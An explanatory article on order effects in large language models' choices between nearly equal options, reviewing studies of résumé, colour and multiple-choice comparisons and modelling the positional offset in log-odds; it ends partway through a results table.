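# Order effects in close choices by large language models

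## What a close call is, and why order shows up in it

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, often pick one option from a short list. A company may ask a model which of two applicants is stronger, or a developer may ask which of two draft answers is better. The order of the list carries no information about the options, yet it can change the pick. Researchers call this an order effect, and it shows most clearly when the options are about equally good.

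A clean case comes from hiring. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, pairs of résumés for the same job. The prompt cast the model as a hiring manager and asked for the name of the stronger candidate, with no explanation. Two of the invented applicants were Ashley Williams and Emily Smith. When both had a résumé from the top quality tier, the model picked Ashley Williams if she was Candidate 1, and it picked Emily Smith if she was Candidate 1. Nothing in either résumé changed between the two requests. The other pairs of names in that tier behaved the same way, across four professions: 192 comparisons, and 192 wins for Candidate 1. (With the weakest résumés, the advantage passed to Candidate 2.)

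### The terms

A close call, or near tie, is a choice between options of nearly equal quality, as the model weighs them. A choice that is close for a person may not be close for a model. Yin and colleagues chose common American names with no obvious social markers, yet Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, picked "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 direct comparisons. A recruiter who ignored the names would have found the choice closer than it was for the model. The quality gap is the size of the difference in quality. Researchers estimate it from human ratings, win rates or the model's own choices, and these estimates can differ.

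An order effect is a change in a model's choice caused only by the order of the options. Primacy bias is an order effect that favours the first option, and recency bias favours the last. Psychologists used "primacy effect" for people's better recall of the start of a list, and *Primacy Effect of ChatGPT* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) applied the term to a language model choosing labels for a text.

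The standard test is the position swap, which asks the same question twice with the two options exchanged. Position consistency is the share of pairs for which the model picks the same option in both orders. Current models still often fail this test. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, Yazan (2026) asked four models which of two qualities, such as honesty and pride, a future update to an AI assistant should improve. Among pairs with a clear answer in each order, the chosen quality changed after the swap in 18.8% of cases for GPT-5.6-Terra and 46.2% for Claude-Sonnet-5, so their position consistency was about 81% and 54%.

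Yazan's question was a forced choice, meaning one that does not allow "tie" or "no preference" as an answer. The hiring prompt was also a forced choice, because it told the model not to reply "N/A". Unlike a person who is free to say that two candidates seem equal, a model in a forced choice has to name one. If quality does not decide the choice, something else must, and the order of the candidates is always available as a basis for choosing.

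Temperature controls the randomness of a model's output. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it computes a score for every token that could come next. Buchanan and Foster (2026) explain in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that the model divides these scores by the temperature and converts the results into probabilities. Near 0, almost all the probability falls on the token with the highest score, so the model gives its most likely answer nearly every time. At 1, the model samples from its unadjusted probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. A preference of 51 to 49 therefore looks the same as one of 99 to 1 at temperature 0, but asking the question repeatedly at temperature 1 reveals the difference.

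### Order in a list and place in a long text

Much of the literature uses "position bias" for two different problems. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. To test the order of answer options, they used MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and put the correct answer to every question in slot A, then B, C and D. In one setting with five solved examples in the prompt, the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-1.7B dropped by 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from A to B. The accuracy of OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2 varied by 2.2 points across all four slots.

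In one test with long texts, models received 20 documents, only one of which held the answer, and the position of that document varied. This tests for an effect known as "lost in the middle", in which a model answers worse when the relevant passage is halfway through a long input. That effect is a failure to find or use a fact, whereas a model comparing two résumés or two colour names in a short prompt can use all the information and still choose whichever came first. Yin and colleagues similarly distinguish favouring certain places in the input, whatever they contain, from favouring an option for its place in a list of choices. The two problems may share causes, but evidence about one is not automatically evidence about the other.

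### The simplest model

The Bradley–Terry model is a standard statistical model of choices between two items. As *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) describes it, each item has a hidden strength, and the log-odds of choosing one item over another equal the difference between their strengths. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the probability that an outcome happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, 1 means about 73%, and 3 means about 95%.

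Let d be the log-odds by which a model favours option A over option B on content. Content here covers everything except place, so it includes the name at the top of a résumé as well as the experience below it. Let b be the positional offset: the amount, in log-odds, that being listed first adds to an option. A positive b is a primacy bias and a negative b a recency bias. Then:

- when A is first, the log-odds of choosing A are d + b;
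- when A is second, the log-odds of choosing A are d − b.

The minus sign appears because B now stands first, and whatever B gains counts against A.

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) traces the order term, b, to Davidson and Beaver's 1977 work on paired comparisons. It applies the term to LLM judges, which are language models that decide which of two or more answers is better, and gives each judge its own b.

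At temperature 0, the model's choice depends only on the sign of the log-odds. It picks A if d + b is above zero when A comes first, and if d − b is above zero when A comes second. If b is positive, the model picks the same option in both orders when |d| is larger than b, and whichever option comes first when |d| is smaller. If b is negative, the same reasoning applies, except that the model picks whichever option comes second when |d| is smaller than |b|. The answer therefore flips exactly when |d| is smaller than |b|.

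Yin and colleagues use a toy example with the same structure. One option is worth 5, the other is worth 5.1, and being listed first adds 0.2. If the weaker option is listed first, it wins by 5.2 to 5.1. If it is listed second, it loses by 5 to 5.3. In the notation above, d is −0.1 and the offset is 0.2.

At temperature 1, the same quantities give the probability of each choice instead of a single choice. With a positional offset of 0.5, the model would choose the first option 62% of the time on a perfect tie.

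| d (lead of A on content) | A chosen when first | A chosen when second | Difference | Answer at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 67% | 43% | 24 points | flips with order |
| 1 | 82% | 62% | 20 points | A in both orders |
| 3 | 97% | 92% | 5 points | A in both orders |

The offset is 0.5 in every row. It changes which option wins most of the time in the first row, but a casual user would never notice it in the last row.

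At temperatures in between, the scores are divided by the temperature, as Buchanan and Foster describe, so both d and b are divided by it too. At temperature 0.1, the log-odds in the first row grow from 0.7 and −0.3 to 7 and −3, so the model picks A 99.9% of the time when A is first and about 5% of the time when it is second. Lowering the temperature makes the model pick the higher-scoring option more often in each order, but it doesn't change the size of d relative to b.

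The calculation can also be reversed to recover d and b from the two log-odds. Their average is d, because the offset cancels, and half their difference is b, because the content cancels. For example, 67% and 43% are log-odds of about 0.7 and −0.3, which give d = 0.2 and b = 0.5. Cai and colleagues prove more generally that a judge's scores and its order effect can both be worked out if the comparisons link all the items and at least one pair appears in both orders. (Their condition also covers some designs without any swapped pair.) The method requires probabilities, because a single swap at temperature 0 shows only whether |d| or |b| is larger.

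Averaging the percentages themselves does not recover d. Suppose d is 1 and b is 2. Without the offset, the model would choose A 73% of the time. With it, the model chooses A 95% of the time in one order and 27% in the other, an average of 61%. The average still shows a preference for A, but a weaker one. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculate this loss for near ties in *OSCAR*. If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time, averaging over both orders leaves only about 36% of its true sensitivity to quality.

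### Why near ties make a fixed offset look large

Percentages are compressed near 0 and 100, so the same offset produces a large order effect in near ties and a very small one in easy cases. A growing order effect therefore does not by itself show a growing bias. If an experimenter makes two answers more alike and the gap between the orders widens from 5 points to 24, an offset held at 0.5 accounts for the whole change, as the table above shows. To show that the bias grew, the experimenter has to show that b grew. Equal order effects can also come from different biases. A 20-point difference takes an offset of about 0.5 at d = 1 but about 1.7 at d = 3, more than three times as strong.

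One of the earliest findings came from Wang and colleagues, who asked ChatGPT to pick a label from a list, at temperature 0, and shuffled the list before every request. On TACRED, where the model picks one of 42 labels for the relation between two things in a sentence, the answer changed after a reshuffle in 87.9% of cases. On Banking77, a set of bank customers' queries, it changed in 35.7%. They concluded that the primacy effect is stronger on harder tasks, and suggested that on such tasks the model understands the text too poorly to tell the labels apart, which in the terms used here means a small d. The offset may have been the same on both tasks, but we can't tell from the count of changed answers.

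Scores for position consistency have a similar problem, because they depend on which pairs are in the test. At temperature 0, a model with an offset of 0.5 would flip on one pair in ten if the test's values of d were spread evenly between −5 and 5, giving a position consistency of 90%. If the test included only the pairs with d between −1 and 1, the same model would flip on half of them, and its score would be 50%.

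Li and colleagues report that "thinking" models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, are nearly immune to position bias on exam questions. Yazan asked questions with no right answer, and the winner often changed with the order. The size of the margin between options probably explains part of this contrast. A capable model will usually favour the right answer to an exam question by a wide margin, so an offset could be present without changing the answer. The comparison is loose, since the two studies used different models and Yazan switched reasoning off, but it is a reason not to read a steady exam score as proof that a model will be steady in close calls.

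At temperature 1, sampling alone makes answers disagree. If d = 0.2 and there is no offset, two independent answers, one in each order, will name the same option only about half the time (50.5%). With an offset of 0.5, they will agree 47.5% of the time. Someone who asked each question once per order and saw half the answers change might therefore report a severe order effect where there was almost none. At temperature 1, an order effect shows up in how often each slot wins over many repeats, because chance disagreement falls evenly on both slots.

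A flip shows only that |d| was smaller than |b|, and b can be very large, so the call may not have been close in any everyday sense. Liu and colleagues found one judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, that picked the first answer in more than 99% of its judgments on swapped pairs. The hiring case is nearly as extreme. If the top-tier résumés were equal in content, 192 wins out of 192 at temperature 1 imply an offset of roughly 4 or more. With an offset of 4, even an applicant whom the model would otherwise choose 95% of the time (d = 3) would win only 27% of the time when listed second. The quality gap therefore has to be measured separately from flips. Otherwise, it would be circular to call a pair close because its answer flipped and then report that flips happen in close pairs.

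### Constant and varying offsets

The additive model assumes that b is fixed for a given model and prompt, and it is best treated as an aid to reasoning. There is decent evidence that it captures a good part of LLM judges' behaviour. Liu and colleagues reanalysed 65,208 judgments from four datasets and found that giving each judge a constant position term reduced the error of predictions on unseen questions by 14% to 23%. Adding terms for answer length, or for whether an answer came from the judge's own model family, helped much less.

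Offsets that differ between models are consistent with this account, because each judge has its own b. *BayesJudge* (2026) fitted position terms for three judges on SummEval, a collection of rated summaries, and all three leaned towards the second answer: DeepSeek-V4-Flash barely (−0.11), GPT-4o-mini moderately (−0.57) and Claude-Haiku-4.5 heavily (−2.35).

The offset b can also vary within a single model. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, measured this directly in Gemma 4-e4b, a small open model from Google. The prompt held two short documents, each recommending a different word as the answer (Agile or Waterfall, for example), and the model had to choose one word. Fitch ran every word pair in four arrangements to cancel out the model's preference for particular words, and expressed the remaining effect of order in log-odds. This effect corresponds to b, although it comes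 from the order of documents rather than of listed options. It favoured the first document in all ten versions of the prompt, but ranged from 0.172 to 0.884 when only the headers and phrasing changed. For a pair with d = 0.5, swapping the documents would change the answer at temperature 0 if b were 0.884, but not if it were 0.172. The exact range is unreliable because it comes from 13 word pairs and one model, but the spread is a good reason to distrust any offset measured with a single prompt.

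An offset that changes with the options is a more serious problem for the simplest form, which treats b as constant. If b is constant and positive, the first slot wins more than half the time over a full set of swaps, whatever the size of d. Changing the quality gap can shrink that advantage towards zero, but it can't turn primacy into recency. Yet under the same prompt, GPT-4o-mini chose the first résumé every time in the top tier and the second every time in the bottom tier, so no single value of b can describe both results. If the pairs were about equal in quality in both tiers, b moved from at least 4 to at most −4.

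The flip condition still holds for each pair of options: at temperature 0, swapping the order changes the answer when |d| is smaller than |b|. But we can no longer apply an offset measured on one set of options to another, such as using a b measured on strong applicants to correct choices between weak ones. A wider gap between the two orders may then mean that the call got closer, that the offset grew, or both. To distinguish these, we need the choice probabilities in both orders for each kind of option, while controlling for the options' quality.

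## Experiments with options of matched quality

Yin and colleagues came closest to that kind of measurement. They tested three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B (an open model from Meta), on choosing a colour for a child's room and choosing between job applicants. In both tasks they sorted the options into four quality tiers and compared only options from the same tier, in every order and at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. Colours have no employers, degrees or personal names that might influence a model, so an order effect that appears in both tasks is less likely to come from details of the résumés.

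### Building the tiers and the pairs

Yin and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to write the résumés for four professions (mechanical engineer, registered nurse, journalist and real estate agent). For each profession, they first asked for an outstanding résumé with top degrees and major accomplishments, then a good but clearly weaker one, then a noticeably weaker one, and finally the weakest, with little relevant experience and few or no achievements. They named these levels Best, Good, Mediocre and Weak. They collected nine such sets per profession and replaced the personal details with invented ones.

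For the colours, the researchers asked each model for lists of colours that it considered comparable, and named the tiers Ideal, Fair, Plain and Harsh. GPT-4o-mini's Ideal colours included Aqua Mist, and its Harsh ones included Onyx. To check the ranking, the researchers compared the options in each tier with those in the tier below, and the models chose the higher-tier options significantly more often in every comparison. The tiers therefore reflect what the models favour, which may not be what people favour. For example, hot pink is a Harsh colour for both Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, but many children like it.

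Within each tier, Yin and colleagues looked for options none of which the model consistently chose over the others. They first picked three options that each won in at least one of the six possible orders. For the colours, they then took two of the three, neither of which consistently beat the other. The three models made different choices, so they did not always compare the same colours or résumés.

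The colour prompt asked which of two colours was best for a kids' room and told the model to answer with exactly one colour and no explanation. Each model answered each question 50 times in each order. In the hiring task, Yin and colleagues repeated the comparisons with different names. They took four male and four female names and formed every same-gender pair. They assigned each pair of names to the two résumés both ways round and showed each version in both orders. This gave 48 comparisons per profession in each tier, or 192 per tier across the four professions.

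### The shift from first place to second

The table gives the share of choices that went to the first of two options at temperature 1. Without an order effect, every figure would be close to 50%.

| Task and model | Top tier | Second tier | Third tier | Lowest tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumés, GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| Résumés, Claude 3 Haiku | 63% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| Résumés, Llama 3 8B | 82% | 83% | 8% | 0% |
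| Colours, GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 89% | 31% | 21% |
| Colours, Claude 3 Haiku | 73% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Colours, Llama 3 8B | 72% | 86% | 60% | 16% |
| Colours, Claude 4 Sonnet | 91% | 16% | 4% | 2% |

Every row starts above 50% and ends below it, so every model has a primacy bias among its best options and a recency bias among its worst. Claude 3 Haiku switches between the top and second tiers in both tasks. GPT-4o-mini also switches there for résumés, but between the second and third tiers for colours. Llama 3 8B switches between the second and third tiers for résumés and between the third and lowest for colours, although its 60% in the third colour tier is not statistically distinguishable from an even split. The tiers have different names in the two tasks because they are not meant to be equivalent in quality, as with a Plain colour and a Mediocre résumé. A switch at a lower tier for colours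 therefore doesn't mean that the primacy bias persists at lower quality there.

The last row shows a later check on Claude 4 Sonnet, a larger and newer Anthropic model. It makes the same switch as the small models, and on colours its recency bias in the lowest tier is stronger than any of theirs. This is some evidence that the behaviour is not limited to small models, though it comes from only one additional model on one task.

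As the first section explained, no constant positional offset fits GPT-4o-mini's résumé results, and none fits any other row either. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the log-odds of choosing the first colour are about 2.3 in the top tier, then −1.7, −3.2 and −3.9 in the next three. Yin and colleagues sampled the answers repeatedly and found small preferences within some pairs, so the pairs are close rather than exactly tied. Such a preference would pull a figure in the table towards 50% but could not move it past 50%.

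Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 weakens the order effect but does not change its direction in any colour tier. At 0, the choices in each tier are concentrated on one position, and at 1, more of them go to the other.

### What the selection of pairs builds in

At temperature 0, nearly every colour pair flips when the order changes, largely because of how the pairs were selected. If a model's answers are nearly deterministic and neither colour wins in both orders, the model must be picking the first colour both times or the second colour both times, and either pattern counts as a flip. Selecting such pairs was a sensible way for Yin and colleagues to study close calls, but the high flip rate does not show that the models are inconsistent in general or how common close calls are. Estimating how often a hiring tool would face such a pair would require drawing pairs of real applicants at random.

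The selection probably also makes the typical order effect look larger, because pairs with a large offset are more likely to pass the filter than pairs with a small one.

An experiment that uses only close pairs can't show that order matters more in close choices than in easy ones, because that comparison requires pairs with different gaps in value. Buchanan and Foster varied the gap and found that position bias was concentrated in pairs whose options had similar value to the model.

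The filter does not favour either direction of the effect, since a pair passes whether the model always chooses the first option or always chooses the second. The shift from favouring the first option in the top tier to favouring the second in the lowest tier is therefore a real finding about these options, not a product of the procedure.

The flipping is less complete for résumés because names also affect the choice. Suppose résumé X beats résumé Y in both orders when X belongs to a man whose name the model favors. If the two men trade résumés, the comparison may become close enough for the order to decide it, and X then wins only half the time. Across both versions, X wins 75% of its comparisons. Yin and colleagues use a similar example to explain why, at temperature 0, some résumés won more than half of their comparisons and others won less than half.

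The experiments used few distinct options. Each colour figure in the table comes from 100 answers about a single pair of colours, and each résumé figure comes from 192 answers about four pairs of résumés, one per profession. Yin and colleagues report p-values as low as 10⁻⁵⁸, but these are based on the number of answers, not the number of pairs. They establish that GPT-4o-mini reliably leans one way on those résumés, but not that it would do so on others of similar quality. The best evidence that it would is that the same shift appears in seven rows of the table and in two unrelated tasks.

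The tiers also differ in content. In the Ideal tier, all four models compared shades of blue or aqua. In the Harsh tier, the pairs were Onyx and Obsidian (for both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet), Black and Hot Pink, and Burgundy and Hot Pink. A model that favoured the first of two blues for any reason would seem to favour the first of two good colours. Blue can't fully explain the result, because Llama 3 8B chose the first of two yellows 86% of the time in its Fair tier. In the résumé task, the weak résumés are probably shorter, because weak candidates have less to list, so length might matter instead of quality. But length can hardly explain the result for colours, whose names are all one to three words long. Quality is the simplest explanation that fits both tasks, though the experiment does not isolate it.

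An experiment could isolate the effect of how the models rate the options by keeping the same pair and changing the question. Onyx and Obsidian, for example, are poor colours for a child's room but reasonable ones for a home cinema. If the advantage moved from the second option to the first when the room changed, those ratings would have to be the cause, since the options would be the same.

The differences between models are the weakest part of the evidence, because the models did not all see the same options. In the Fair tier, GPT-4o-mini chose the first colour 89% of the time when given Gentle Coral and Buttercream Yellow, while Claude 4 Sonnet did so 16% of the time when given Gentle Coral and Lilac. The gap may come from the models or from the colours. For the same reason, anyone who followed Yin and colleagues' suggestion to treat a first-place advantage as a sign of two good options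 would have to find the crossing point again for each model and task.

### Three options and the middle place

Yin and colleagues also gave the models three options at a time, in all six orders. Each cell below shows the percentages of 240 choices at temperature 1 that went to the first, middle and last option.

| Task and model | Top tier | Second tier | Third tier | Lowest tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
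| Résumés, GPT-4o-mini | 90 / 9 / 1 | 8 / 86 / 6 | 2 / 92 / 6 | 3 / 82 / 15 |
| Résumés, Claude 3 Haiku | 52 / 20 / 28 | 29 / 47 / 24 | 6 / 36 / 58 | 2 / 24 / 74 |
| Résumés, Llama 3 8B | 61 / 16 / 23 | 48 / 15 / 37 | 9 / 38 / 52 | 3 / 35 / 62 |
| Colours, GPT-4o-mini | 81 / 16 / 3 | 55 / 31 / 14 | 3 / 83 / 14 | 5 / 31 / 64 |
| Colours, Claude 3 Haiku | 61 / 32 / 7 | 0 / 20 / 80 | 4 / 28 / 68 | 14 / 69 / 17 |
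| Colours, Llama 3 8B | 60 / 16 / 24 | 40 / 10 / 49 | 21 / 24 / 55 | 5 / 15 / 80 |

(Anyone who looks up the résumé figures will find them under the names of the colour tiers, apparently a labelling slip.)

In the top tier, the first option leads in every row, as it does with pairs. In lower tiers, the choices shift away from the first option, but not always to the last. With résumés, GPT-4o-mini shifts directly from the first option to the middle one, which it favors for three tiers. Yin and colleagues call this a centrality bias and also attribute it to Claude 3 Haiku. But the middle option leads in only six of the 24 cells, four of which belong to GPT-4o-mini, and it never leads for Llama 3 8B.

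The label "centrality" is ambiguous because the middle of three options is also the second. GPT-4o-mini picked the second of two résumés 77%, 97% and 100% of the time in the same three tiers where it favoured the middle of three. A tendency to choose Candidate 2 when the candidates are not outstanding would produce both results, and neither "recency" nor "centrality" would describe that tendency well.

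Tests with more options could help separate these explanations. Yin and colleagues ran one with four options, using all 24 orders at temperature 0, and all three models still strongly preferred particular positions. But this test used only colours, whereas GPT-4o-mini's preference for the middle was most consistent when the options were résumés. The four colours were also picked by hand, and the choice of colour clearly affected the results. Claude 3 Haiku chose Pale Periwinkle 42 times out of 96 and Soft Terracotta 4 times. If only position had mattered, it would have chosen each colour 24 times.

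The middle preference was already known in people, although Yin and colleagues present it as new in both people and machines. According to the eye-tracking study *best thing is always in the middle*, Christenfeld first described it in 1995, under nearly the same name, "centrality preference". *Reachability Does Not Explain the Middle Preference* (Rodway, Schepman and Thoma, 2016) reviews a good deal of later work. For example, people tend to take the middle of three marker pens, and they avoid the end cubicles in a row of four toilets.

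People's preference for a position can also depend on the quality of the options. Rodway and colleagues reanalysed data from Li and Epley's *When the best appears to be saved for last* (2009), in which participants chose from three faces or three paintings shown side by side. When all three were good, 26 people chose the left one, 44 the middle and 27 the right. When all three were bad, the numbers were 23, 28 and 45. People leaned towards the last position when the options were bad, much as Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B do with weak résumés. When the options were good, people leaned towards the middle, whereas all three models favour the first.

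Rodway and colleagues also describe an experiment close to the one that is missing for models. All participants saw the same kinds of pictures, but some were asked which they most preferred and others which they least preferred. Only those asked for their most preferred picture showed a preference for the middle. The question therefore changed the effect of position, and the content of the pictures could not explain the difference.

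Li and Epley argue that when people see options one after another, fading memory makes the earlier good ones seem less good and the earlier bad ones less bad. This should favor the last of several good options and the first of several bad ones, the opposite of what Yin and colleagues found in models. In *First Is Best*, Carney and Banaji (2012) showed people two options in quick succession and found that they preferred the first, even when the options were criminals. Some human results therefore resemble the models' shift, but none of these studies matches it exactly.

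### Order compared with gender and names

To compare the order effect with gender bias, Yin and colleagues ran 1,024 further comparisons per model at each temperature, each between a man and a woman. For each tier, they noted which position had won more often in the same-gender comparisons, then counted how often it won in the mixed ones. At temperature 1, GPT-4o-mini chose the applicant in the favoured position 92.8% of the time and Claude 3 Haiku 84.3%.

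For Llama 3 8B, the paper gives 72.3% in the main text and 86.5% in Appendix J. The higher figure agrees with the results for each tier. Counting the Good tier as favouring the second candidate would produce the lower one, but Llama chose the first candidate in 79% of that tier's mixed comparisons and 83% of its same-gender ones. The error weakens the paper's argument by understating the effect of order. On a scale from 0 (an even split) to about 1.57 (one side always wins), the paper reports an effect size of 0.46 for order in Llama, which matches the lower figure. With 86.5%, it would be about 0.82, compared with 0.22 for gender.

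The models mostly favored women, choosing them in 50% to 71% of comparisons, depending on the model and tier. On these measures, order had a larger effect than gender in every case but one. The exception was the Best tier for Claude 3 Haiku, which chose the first applicant 55% of the time and the woman 71% of the time.

However, these percentages understate the gender preference. If a model always picks the second applicant and the test includes both orders, women win exactly half the time, even if the model would otherwise favor one gender. GPT-4o-mini's 50% in the Weak tier is therefore not evidence that it treats men and women equally, because the order effect would have hidden any gender preference.

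Log-odds give a fairer comparison of gender and order effects where neither position wins every time. In the Good tier, GPT-4o-mini chose the woman 40.6% of the time when she was listed first and the man 6.2% of the time when he was. By the method in the first section, the woman's advantage was about 1.2 in log-odds and the second applicant's was about 1.5. For Llama 3 8B in the same tier, the woman's advantage was about 1.4 and the first applicant's was about 1.8. These estimates are rough because each pools four professions. Order still had the larger effect, but by a much smaller margin than Yin and colleagues' overall effect sizes suggest.

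The comparison with names has the same problem. In the three-résumé test, each of the 30 invented applicants would have been chosen 32 times if names made no difference. Claude 3 Haiku, which also favoured Christopher Taylor in the pairs, chose him 62 times and Nicole Harris 8 times. Llama 3 8B had weaker preferences among the names. GPT-4o-mini chose every name between 26 and 38 times, which Yin and colleagues took as evidence of little or no name bias.

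But each name appeared equally often in each position, so a model that always chose the middle résumé would choose every name exactly 32 times. A model with name preferences weaker than its order effect would also choose each name about 32 times. In a separate test with pairs, Yin and colleagues did find a small preference among male names in GPT-4o-mini, with Brandon Lewis ranked highest and Andrew Harris lowest. The even count in the three-way test may therefore reflect a strong order effect more than a lack of name preference.

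### Random pairs and newer models

Most of the models in these tests are now old, and the tests used only pairs that passed a filter. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models on unfiltered pairs. They asked each model to choose between two numbers, two common first names or two invented city names, choices that have no correct answer. They paired the items at random, asked about each pair in both orders at temperature 1, and repeated everything with 50 rewordings of the question "Which of these two names do you prefer?"

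Most of the order effects were small. For first names, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first option 82% of the time and Qwen 3.5 35B 57%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini chose it only 51% or 52% of the time. Blumer and colleagues describe this as a consistent primacy preference across all the models, which overstates a result of 51%. For numbers, the rate ranged from 48% for GPT-5 Mini to 63% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

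These results do not establish that newer models have mostly overcome the problem, partly because many of the pairs were not close calls for the models. The larger of two numbers won 70% to 79% of the time, and names popular among babies born in 2020 also did well. Averaging over easy and hard pairs understates the order effect in the hard ones.

Second, the figures are averages over 50 wordings, which did not all shift choices in the same direction. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned more towards the first option when the question was phrased as an instruction, and possibly more towards the second when it contained a parenthesis. An overall 50% could therefore come from two opposite effects cancelling out. Yin and colleagues used only one wording for each task, so we don't know whether their crossing points would hold if the question were rephrased.

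The direction of the offset also changed with the kind of item. GPT-5 Mini chose the first option 51% of the time for first names but only 39% for cities, although the 50 wordings were the same apart from the noun. This supports the idea that the offset depends on what the model is comparing. It does not test the link with quality, because Blumer and colleagues did not grade the items as good or bad.

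*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reports an audit of four models that compared two résumés and could declare a tie. All four chose the stronger résumé significantly more often when it came second. One résumé was better by design, so this did not test matched options, but the direction agrees with the second-place advantage that Yin and colleagues found for most résumés below the top tier. When the models had to choose one of four résumés, they were most likely to choose the strongest, though its chances varied with the order.

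### Candidates with identical traits

The surest way to match two candidates in quality is to give them the same traits. Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, did this by adapting a 1946 experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, who found that people form a better impression of someone when a list of the person's traits starts with the good ones. Hämäläinen generated 200 pairs of job candidates from Asch's vocabulary. Both candidates in a pair had the same three positive and three negative traits, but one description listed the positive traits first and the other listed the negative ones first. For example, one candidate might be humorous, strong, important, restrained, ungenerous and unreliable, and the other restrained, ungenerous, unreliable, humorous, strong and important.

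Under the prompt, only one candidate could be interviewed, and the model had to answer only A or B. GPT-4o chose the candidate whose positive traits were listed first in 65.5% of cases and the other in 31%. Gemini 1.5 Flash chose each candidate in 47.5% of cases and answered "Neither" in the remaining 5%. Despite the instruction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to choose every time and sensibly pointed out that the two candidates had exactly the same characteristics.

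Hämäläinen tested a different order effect from the one in Yin and colleagues' study. He systematically varied the order of the traits inside each description and randomly chose which candidate was A and which was B. He does not report how often A won, and he did not repeat the questions with the candidates swapped, which would have distinguished between two explanations for Gemini's even split. The model may have had no preference, or it may have picked Candidate A nearly every time, since A had the positive traits first in about half the pairs.

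In a second experiment, Hämäläinen eliminated candidate order by asking the models to rate each candidate separately from 1 to 5. Claude now complied with the request and gave both candidates in a pair the same score 77.5% of the time, while GPT-4o did so 67.5% of the time. When the scores differed, all three models usually gave the higher score to the candidate whose negative traits came first. Gemini rated that candidate higher in 59% of all pairs and the other candidate higher in only 1.5%. GPT-4o had favoured the candidate whose positive traits came first when choosing between two, but in separate ratings it scored that candidate higher in only 9.5% of pairs and the candidate whose negative traits came first higher in 23%.

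Part of this may come from Asch's word list, which counts "shrewd" and "restrained" as negative traits. If a model scores shrewdness as a strength, some of the descriptions would not start badly for that model. But the word list can't explain why the two candidates in a pair got different scores, because their traits were identical. Rating candidates one at a time removes the order of the options but not the order of the information about each candidate, and that was enough for Gemini to give the two candidates different scores in most pairs.

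## Experiments that make the choice harder or change the model

Yin and colleagues compared only close options. Other experiments give the same model both easy and hard choices. They are based on the idea that order affects hard choices more, which goes back at least to 2023.

### The early uncertainty hypothesis

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, proposed that order changes an answer when the model is unsure which of its top two or three options is right and also favours certain places in the list. They tested GPT-4 and InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, on five sets of multiple-choice questions. For each set, they calculated the highest and lowest accuracy a model could get if the correct answers were used to pick the best or worst order for every question. The difference is the share of questions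 that the model gets right in some orders and wrong in others. On CSQA, a set of common-sense questions with five options, the difference was 23 percentage points for GPT-4 and 43 for InstructGPT. On abstract algebra, it was 53 and 70.

This sensitivity was strongly correlated with the models' error rates, as the hypothesis predicts. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also asked the models whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, and the models answered yes for over 94% of the questions that order affected. This figure is hard to interpret without the rate for unaffected questions, since a model that answers yes to nearly every question would produce the same result.

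Their best evidence comes from moving only some of the options. They placed the right answer and its strongest rival in the most and least favourable positions and left the other options in their existing order. On CSQA, this alone reproduced 63% of GPT-4's sensitivity to order. When they fixed the two leading options next to each other and reordered the rest, only 23% remained. The figures for abstract algebra were 53% and 15%. Most of the order effect therefore depended on the positions of the two leading options. GPT-4 was most likely to pick its favourite when it came first and the rival last, whereas InstructGPT was most likely to do so when those positions were swapped.

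One result in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024) bears on this hypothesis, though the researchers did not test it. They asked five models, at temperature 0, to compare every pair of options in both orders for 1,140 four-option MMLU questions. Position consistency ranged from 67% for GPT-4o to 83% for Qwen-1.5-110B, an open model from Alibaba. Yet GPT-4o was the most accurate of the five, ranking the right answer first 84% of the time.

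Near ties could explain why the most accurate model was the least consistent. Four options make six pairs, three that include the right answer and three that include only wrong ones. A model that picks the right answer may have only a slight preference between two wrong ones. In line with this, when Zhao and colleagues deleted the right answer and asked for a new ranking, the remaining options changed places more than when they deleted a wrong one. Scoring consistency separately for the two kinds of pair would show whether this explanation is right.

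### Taking away the evidence

Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025), in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, made the same questions harder in steps. They used 7,609 questions from SQuAD-it, an Italian reading test with the answers contained in passages, and had Google's Gemini 2 write a plausible wrong answer for each question. At the low level of uncertainty, a model saw the passage, the question and both answers. At the medium level, it saw only the question and both answers, so it had to rely on what it had learned in training. At the high level, it saw only the question and two irrelevant answers, also written by Gemini 2. They asked every question with the answers in both orders.

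The experiments also used two sets of English texts that people had judged. The first, WebGPT, is an OpenAI dataset of answers to open-ended questions, in which human raters scored pairs of answers. The second contains Reddit arguments from ChangeMyView, a forum where users mark the replies that changed their minds. Each cell below shows how often the model chose the better text when it came first and when it came second, as percentages.

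| Material | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemini 1.5 | Gemini 2 | Phi-4 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: passage given | 94.0 / 84.6 | 91.8 / 90.7 | 93.0 / 90.9 | 93.0 / 91.3 | 92.3 / 91.2 |
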